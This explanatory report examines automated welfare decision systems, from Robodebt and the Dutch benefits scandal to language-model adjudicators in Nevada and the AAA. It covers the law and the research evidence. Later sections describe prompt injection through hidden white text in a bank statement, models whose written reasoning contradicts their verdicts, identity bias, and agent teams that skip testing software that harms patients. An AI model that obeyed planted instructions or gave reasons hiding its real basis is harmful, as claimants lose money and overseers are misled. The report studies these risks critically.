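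Secrecy had helped the Australian government keep Robodebt going, but it lost the Dutch government its case in The Hague, because the judges expected the state to show that its intrusion was justified. The state did not appeal. However, the judgment ended only SyRI. It did not help the parents in the childcare benefits scandal, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a new law allowing groups of agencies to combine their data.

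Class actions come closest to correcting a whole system, since one case can lead to refunds for people who never complained. They are also slow. The Robodebt class action took about a year to reach its first settlement and more than six years to reach its last.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

All these checks depend on someone noticing a problem. The EU's AI Act of 2024 instead puts duties on developers and agencies before a system goes into use. The Act treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must check their training data, test accuracy and keep logs. Agencies must assess the effect on people's rights before first use, register the system, assign competent staff to oversee it, and suspend it if they have reason to think it puts people's rights at risk.

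These duties are useful, but the Act would not have covered several of the systems that did the most harm. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which probably excludes Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and HMRC's travel check. A learned model like Amsterdam's is plainly AI, but an agency could argue that choosing whom to investigate is different from judging eligibility.

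The EU AI Act classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but it makes an explicit exception for those that detect financial fraud. A model that freezes someone's wages may therefore be exempt from the strict rules that apply to a model that refuses her a loan. The exception lets banks react quickly to new scams, but it applies however long a freeze lasts.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the European Parliament and national governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses such as benefits. Under the original Act, public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

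### Britain's law on bank data

Britain's Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 mainly gives the government more power to find and recover money. The Department for Work and Pensions can require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits, including Universal Credit, and show signs that the claimant may not qualify. One sign is savings above £16,000, the usual limit for Universal Credit. Banks report the matching accounts but must not share transaction details. The department can also take debts directly from the bank accounts of some people who no longer claim benefits and refuse to repay.

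Suppose a claimant receives £20,000 in compensation for an injury. Her bank will see that she is over the savings limit, but the rules for Universal Credit ignore such money for the first year. The match is a good reason to ask about her savings, but not to stop her payments. Ministers have promised that staff will make the decisions, and an independent person must review the power every year. An annual review is a slow way to protect claimants in a system of this size, given that HMRC opened all the enquiries in its first Child Benefit rollout within three months.

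### Australia's unfinished response

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of each system, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts (recommendation 17.1). It also asked for a body with power to monitor and audit automated systems (recommendation 17.2).

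In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. Carney warns that the workings of a future scheme could therefore stay hidden in the same way. Officials consulted on a framework in late 2024, but the consultation paper barely covered who would enforce it.

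In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would develop a framework regulating federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their software makes using personal information, though they need not explain how it makes them.

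Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to carry out both recommendations. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says the bill would require disclosure, a right to quick review, and human oversight with power to override high-risk decisions. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports her complaint that the government accepted the recommendations without implementing them. The bill had its second reading speech the same day, and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) records no vote. The bill is unlikely to pass without government support.

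Australia has done more to repair its existing checks. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. It can publish important rulings from private hearings, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. An agency has three months to explain what it has done in response. A 2025 law requires officials to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

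Two later failures give an early indication of how well this works. For years, Services Australia wrongly divided people's earnings when a period of work overlapped two benefit fortnights, causing at least 100,000 incorrect payments. After a tribunal ruling in 2024, the government paused recovery of the resulting debts. The tribunal's president referred the problem to the review council, the first systemic referral, but the council decided not to hold an inquiry.

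The other failure concerned software that penalises unemployed people who miss job-search requirements. A law change in April 2022 gave officials discretion over whether to cancel payments, but the software kept cancelling them automatically. The tribunal never detected this, and the department took ten months to pause the cancellations after recognising the problem. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the harshest penalties would resume in late October 2026. Advocates objected that the government had not shown it had fixed the scheme.

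Appeals can expose a fault only if people appeal and the tribunal has time to look for patterns. Tribunals may now have less time to do so. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### Which duties would have caught which failure

Robodebt went ahead even though Social Services had received unfavourable legal advice about it in 2014, before the launch. The Royal Commission recommended requiring officials to attach such advice to any proposal that goes to Cabinet. Ministers would then at least have known that the scheme might be unlawful when they approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since improved this process. Such a requirement would have helped Dutch parents less, because the Netherlands'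 highest administrative court agreed with the tax office's harsh reading of the law until 2019.

Publishing the rules would have helped more with Robodebt. Carney writes that even the lawyers who challenged the scheme in court did not know its finer details. People with casual jobs could have spotted the flaw in an instruction to divide a year's pay by 26. The flaw in Michigan's rule that silence proved fraud would have been just as easy to see. Carney wants all welfare algorithms disclosed. That goes too far for some rules that select cases, such as HMRC's 12-week cut-off, but agencies have no good reason to hide how they calculate a debt.

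When a system learns its scores from data, a measured error rate is more informative than published code. Suppose an agency thoroughly investigates a random sample of 400 flags and finds that 60% were wrong. The true error rate is then very likely to be between 55% and 65%. At two hours a case, the investigation would take five people about a month. But an agency can ignore its own figures, as the Australian agency did after its 2014 test of income averaging, so an outside body should choose the sample and publish the result.

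An auditor could have measured the error rate accurately and still missed the Dutch scandal. If the auditor checked only whether each flagged family had made a mistake, a €50 shortfall would have counted as a correct flag. To see how disproportionate the penalty was, the auditor would also have had to record the €14,400 demand that followed.

HMRC needed a named official responsible for the whole project, because nobody senior had to approve moving the employment check. That alone would not have prevented Robodebt's failure, since the departments already had many senior officials in charge. Some of them had good reason to fear that an honest answer would damage their careers.

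This is a reason for officials to set stop conditions in advance that they cannot quietly waive. An agency could be required to pause if more than a fifth of its sampled flags were wrong, or if a tribunal rejected the same method five times. The tribunal rule would probably have halted Robodebt in 2017. The error-rate rule would have helped HMRC only if it also banned expansion before the results came in, because HMRC increased the number of enquiries before it had decided any of the early cases.

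Finally, when an agency discovers that a rule is wrong, it should have to find everyone the rule affected and repay them without waiting for claims. This depends on good records. The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so to find the ones that had reached the tribunal, Royal Commission staff needed people to search debt files by hand for suspiciously identical fortnightly earnings. If an agency recorded which version of a rule it used for each decision, it could list the affected cases in minutes. A duty to repay everyone would also give finance ministries a reason to care about wrongful flags before a system launches.

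### Why better law may not be enough

Carney argues that most of these reforms leave the pressure behind Robodebt in place. Australian departments have to find savings for the budget, and the department that paid benefits could not change benefits policy, which Social Services controlled. It could save money only by running its services more cheaply or by recovering more from claimants, and Robodebt was expected to do both. Governments prepare large savings measures in secret, so Carney also doubts that they will consult claimants before announcing one.

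This account convincingly explains why officials wanted to believe in the scheme, but it is a weaker reason to expect little from legal duties. A court case eventually forced the government to stop despite the same budget pressure, but stopping it took four years. Carney's own answer includes a regulator with enforcement powers that does not have to wait for complaints.

Agencies object that such safeguards cost money and let fraud continue in the meantime. The British government expects its 2025 Act to save £1.5 billion over five years. If the savings came in evenly, a three-month delay would cost £75 million. Carney accepts that it has never been realistic to hold a full public hearing before each new system, like those for planning permission, partly because of cost and delay.

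A trial avoids much of this cost. An agency can start with a few hundred cases, keep paying people while it checks them, and expand once it knows how many flags are wrong. It can also reserve the heaviest duties for systems that could do the most harm. Carney opposes ranking welfare systems by risk, because the errors in the divided-earnings case looked trivial fortnight by fortnight. But an agency could measure risk by multiplying the likely error by the number of people affected. An error of $5 a fortnight for 100,000 people comes to $13 million a year, which is not a low risk.

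Carney adds that a trial will work only if the finance department accepts that the promised savings may shrink. If the government has already counted the savings in its budget, officials who find that half the debts are false will have to report a shortfall as well as a software fault.

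## What changes when a language model decides the case

A language model can read a letter explaining that a job ended in December, which Robodebt's software could not do when it divided a person's annual income by 26. A few American states and one large arbitration body now use such models on individual cases, mostly in roles that stop just short of deciding them.

### Current uses

Ohio's unemployment adjudicators, who decide whether someone qualifies for benefits, had to search through a 470-page policy manual and two bodies of state law. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reports that generative AI has cut the time they spend on this research. The model gives adjudicators information without recommending a decision, but it could still affect their decisions by missing an exception to a rule.

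Software companies also sell language models that triage bank alerts. A model that passes an alert to an analyst only selects the case for review. If the bank lets the model dismiss alerts by itself, the model decides those cases, though wrongly dismissing an alert helps a criminal rather than harming an honest customer.

Nevada's tool comes much closer to deciding cases against people. When someone appeals an unemployment decision, a state referee holds a video hearing. A Google system reads the transcript, compares the case with earlier ones and with the law, and recommends a decision to the referee, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The state began the project when it had a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals.

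The tool can draft a ruling in five minutes, and The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that the referee's check may take another 10 to 30. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A simple appeal could therefore take longer with the tool, while a complicated one could be much quicker if half an hour is enough to check it.

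In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law and overlooked documents, problems the department says it has fixed. The contract requires nine out of ten rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers. On a backlog of 40,000, that would allow 4,000 wrong drafts, and those people would depend on the referees to catch the errors. In NASCIO's *NV Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nevada called the results "transformational" and cited response times up to 75% shorter, although the tool was not yet handling live appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says that the state has since introduced the tool and that claimants can't opt out.

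The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private dispute resolution, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, each side submits its documents and checks the model's summary of its case. The model then analyses the evidence and drafts an award, which is formally a recommendation that a human arbitrator can revise before issuing. Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator, a choice that Nevada's claimants don't get. However, the parties never see the model's draft.

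Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AI arbitrator had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because the two parties to a dispute rarely both agree to use it. The association promises savings of 20–25% in time and at least 35% in cost, based on early testing.

A model can also become the adjudicator without anyone announcing it. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because an AI tool had invented every legal citation in it. A human had signed the award, but nobody had properly checked the reasons for it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind to be publicly reported. The court allowed arbitrators to use AI for help but not to hand over the decision. Barry Sookman (2026), a lawyer, traces the ruling to the maxim that "he who decides must hear".

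### One student before two models

A student in Deanna Amato's position might earn $20,800 by December, as in the earlier Robodebt example, then stop work and claim a student benefit, truthfully declaring no earnings. The tax record would show the total but not when she earned it.

The first model is instructed to average the student's income across fortnights if she can't document what she earned in each one. She confirms her employer and the total, because both are right, and the model calculates the same false debt as before, $5,233.80. Its letter would probably be better than Robodebt's, since the model could show the calculation and answer her questions about it. But if she replies that she had already left the job and has lost her payslips, its instructions still require it to raise a debt. A capable model might warn the department that the law requires it to use her actual income for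 each fortnight, but Robodebt went ahead despite such a warning from lawyers.

The second model is allowed to request evidence and to close a case without a debt. It requests the date the job ended and her last payslip, if she has it. Many payslips show the total earned so far in the financial year. Hers, from late December, shows $20,800, which equals the employer's figure for the whole year, so she earned nothing there afterwards and owes nothing.

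If she has lost the payslip, the model can request the payroll dates from her employer. If the employer has closed, only the annual total is available, and the model should conclude that the department has not proved a debt. Payroll dates would also identify anyone who had really earned the $20,800 while on benefit.

Both models could be the same software. The student's debt depends on the rule and the powers that the department gives it.

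### Failures a capable model could reduce

Casual workers often have payslips from several employers, with different pay periods and layouts. A language model can convert these into fortnightly figures, and it should be better than Robodebt at recognising two versions of an employer's name as one business. It can also detect evidence that contradicts a flag. HMRC opened enquiries into claims for children born after the family had supposedly left Britain. A model reading the whole file could have caught that mismatch before anyone stopped a payment.

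Asking good questions is hard to automate because an adjudicator has to work out which missing fact would decide the case. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a model that drafts such questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old cases in which people had quit their jobs, using the model only in some weeks. Reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

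The model saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. Adjudicators spent the time they gained on editing the drafts, and reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the model's own. Only 22% of drafts went through unchanged, so there was little sign of automation bias.

The model did better against past practice. Reviewers preferred its unedited questions to those the state had sent in 54% of 90 comparisons, and preferred the old ones in 31%. However, they favoured questions from the trial's adjudicators working without AI over the old ones by a wider margin, 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or more careful because they were in a trial, and they had no backlog. An agency might get much of the same improvement by giving staff more time, if it could afford to.

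The tool seemed to help some adjudicators far more than others. Two said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and their questionnaires improved enough to match their colleagues'. Two people are too few to prove much, but claimants would benefit if a model mainly helped the weaker interviewers. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own secure system, so a stronger one might do better.

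### The case for AI adjudicators

A fair comparison has to start with how badly people now decide these cases. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 20–40% of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system contain errors, and that 44% of refusals of food benefits are incorrect. The second figure includes procedural mistakes, so some of the people refused may not have qualified anyway. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for disability appeals, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

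A fast decision matters most to people with no savings. For Nadia, the housing benefit claimant in the earlier example, a sound decision within a week would have cut the cost of waiting from £3,000 to £150. A model can also explain the same letter to her five times, at night and in her first language, without making another claimant wait on the phone.

Equal treatment is a further advantage. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 American federal judges. The task was to decide which of two states' laws applied to a passenger hurt in a car accident. The passenger was due $750,000 for pain and suffering, but one state's law would cap the sum at $250,000. Versions of the case differed in the governing rule, the place of the accident and which party seemed more sympathetic. The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time,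 while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so every time.

Sympathy did not sway the judges in that experiment, but it had swayed 31 federal judges in an earlier one about a war crimes appeal. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) found that an older model, GPT-4o, followed precedent in the same appeal and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. A claimant who seems unsympathetic might reasonably prefer the model.

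An agency can also test a model in ways it can't test an official. Before the model decides real cases, the agency can submit a thousand test cases twice, changing only the surname. Once the model is in use, the agency can afford to have every decision checked a second time. At an assumed $5 each, rereading all 67,700 of Michigan's fraud findings would have cost about $340,000, a tiny fraction of what the state collected in penalties. Even if the model only picked out files with no evidence of intent, investigators would have known which findings to review.

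Claimants can also use models to understand a notice, list the documents that would answer it and draft an appeal if they can't afford a lawyer. Tribunals are already struggling with the extra work this help creates, which is a reason to give them better tools too.

Criminals can now use AI to produce a convincing payslip, lease and set of bank statements for an invented person in minutes, then repeat the process thousands of times. An agency whose staff check each lease by ringing the landlord would have to pay many of these claims or make everyone wait. This is a strong argument for using AI to examine documents and briefly delay suspicious new claims, but a weaker one for letting a model impose penalties, which need a much higher threshold than a request for more evidence.

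### Failures that would remain

A model that always follows the rules will also follow bad ones. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the formal law as an error, but also discuss the view that judges sometimes depart from it in pursuit of justice. If that is right, they write, a model's strictness may endanger the rule of law. Under the Dutch tax office's reading of childcare law, a family that was €50 short on its contribution owed €14,400. An official who refused to demand that money would have failed a test like Posner and Saran's, while GPT-5 might have passed by demanding it.

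Missing data also limits any model. HMRC's travel records did not include a family's drive home from Dublin, so a model would have to ask the family whether they had returned and wait for an answer before stopping their payments.

Even if a language model reads claims better than older software, most of its flags could still be wrong because fraud is rare. In the earlier example of a million claims, the software wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate ones. If a language model halved that rate and still caught 80% of the frauds, about 60% of its flags would be wrong.

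An agency that depends on the money it recovers will have the same reasons to be harsh. It can tell a model to treat silence as an admission, as Michigan did with MiDAS. It can also choose between two models by how much debt each one raises, which would make a model that requests the student's payslip look worse.

### New failures

A claimant can't cross-examine a model about its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, noticed that a model acting as judge occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that seemed to favour the other. Such a mismatch would be harder to detect if the reasoning fit the decision. Suppose a model treats a claimant as less credible because of how she writes, but gives a gap in her payslips as the reason. She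 might supply the missing payslips and win, but nobody would discover the bias, and it would also affect the next person who writes like her.

This matters more when the notice sent to the claimant is all that anyone outside the agency can see. In California's food benefit programme, that notice is often the only public explanation of how the agency applied the rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025).

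How thoughtful a model sounds is also a poor guide to how well it decides. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with experts who assess people with neurodevelopmental disorders for disability benefits. The models scored much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility. Yet neither group showed a significant link between its assessments of how well a person could function and its decisions to grant the benefit.

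#### Wording and identity

A language model can reach different results on the same facts when the wording changes, and sometimes even when it doesn't. Posner and Saran describe a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 were asked which side should win a legal dispute. Some gave unstable answers to as many as half of the questions, even though the wording was identical and the researchers had set the models to vary as little as possible. Those models are now old. GPT-5's perfect score shows that newer ones do much better when the law is clear, but disputed benefit cases are often less clear.

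*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether a user's identity affects a model's answers by adding a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. Some questions gave all the facts relevant to a US benefit and asked whether the user was eligible, so the earlier conversation should have made no difference. The two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, often answered differently for women than for men, and for Black users than for white users. In some of the five subject areas tested, this happened on more than half of the questions.

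The test counted any statistically significant difference, and with thousands of conversations even a small difference can be significant. The conversations may also have differed in subject as well as style. Still, an agency would struggle to justify even a small difference in how it treats people with identical facts. Removing names from the file would not be enough, because the claimant's own words can reveal who she is. Kearney and colleagues also cite research in which models recommended harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in African American English than for those whose tweets were in standard English.

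If a language model relies on a search tool to find the rules, the search can fail on plain language before the model starts to reason. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested keyword-based search on questions about public benefits. The tools looked reliable when the questions used an agency's vocabulary but failed on everyday wording. Adding related terms to each search partly fixed this with little overhead.

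#### Advocates and hidden instructions

An adjudicator should change its mind when it hears a good argument, but not just because one side has a better writer. Suttle and Lillis measured how much the writer matters, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the real judges. Four models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of other or similar models decided who should win. Each advocate argued randomly assigned sides, so one that won more than half the time did so through its arguments rather than the merits of its side.

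The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. With large commercial models as judges, that range was roughly 66% to 79%. The cases were deliberately hard, and good arguments should matter in hard cases. But a benefits agency can prepare its best arguments once and reuse them, while a claimant may be typing hers on a phone, so access to a better model could decide who keeps their money.

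A fraudster could also use an attack known as prompt injection, such as hiding a line of white text in a bank statement that tells the model to approve the claim. A person would not see the text, but the model might follow it. A former employer could use the same trick against an honest worker in a reply disputing her claim. Developers train models to resist such attacks, but a criminal gang can keep trying variations, and one that works may work on every claim.

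#### One mistake in every case

Suppose 100 officials decide 100 cases each, and five of them misunderstand a rule that applies to every case. They make 500 wrong decisions, and claimants who compare letters may notice that similar people got different results. If one model decides all 10,000 cases and misunderstands the rule, all 10,000 decisions are wrong in the same way, and the consistency makes the error look like policy. The agency can correct a single model's error more easily, by rerunning every case, but only after someone finds it.

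### Teams of models that check less

An agency might try to find mistakes by dividing the work among several AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in steps. One could read payslips, another calculate the debt and a third write the letter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with this arrangement.

Researchers asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. It could not meet both goals, so the models had to choose how many patients to put at risk to save money. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight other agents.

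With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. An agency therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one that behaved well alone, will make a safe team.

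Much of the sepsis gap between the single agent and the team came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system or discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to fix it when they did. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. In a benefits team, the agent calculating a debt might similarly assume that the agent reading payslips had checked the dates, though nobody has tested that directly.

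Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. HMRC's travel check had no person with that responsibility and authority. For one model on the news task, the remedy only partly closed the gap, and the study covered only Anthropic's models.

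### When a model also hears the appeal

An appeal is useful only if whoever hears it can see what the first decision-maker missed. Two models may miss the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

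false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that arises because the models tend to fail on the same claims.

Suppose a model judges 10,000 honest people and wrongly finds fraud in 10% of the cases. All 1,000 people accused appeal to a second model, which has the same error rate and reads the same files. If the models' errors were unrelated, the second would wrongly confirm 100 of the accusations. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, it would confirm 325. Those 325 people would be told that an independent review had agreed with the original decision.

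The study tested 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false statements. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. Most of the statements were much simpler than a benefits dispute, so the exact figures may not apply to one, but the problem is probably not limited to simple facts.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the models another way. Each model's accuracy mattered more than which company made it. They also cite research suggesting that a panel of nine leading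 models provides only about as much information as two independent votes.

Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mistakes of more accurate models tend to be more alike. In one set of tests, a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of them, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so fewer people would need to appeal, but a second model's opinion would be less useful to those who did.

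New evidence can lead an appeal to a different result from the first decision. If the first decision about the student relied on an annual total and her appeal includes the December payslip, even the same model could change the outcome. But if both models had instructions to average her income regardless, the payslip would not help, and she would need someone with the power to reject the rule.
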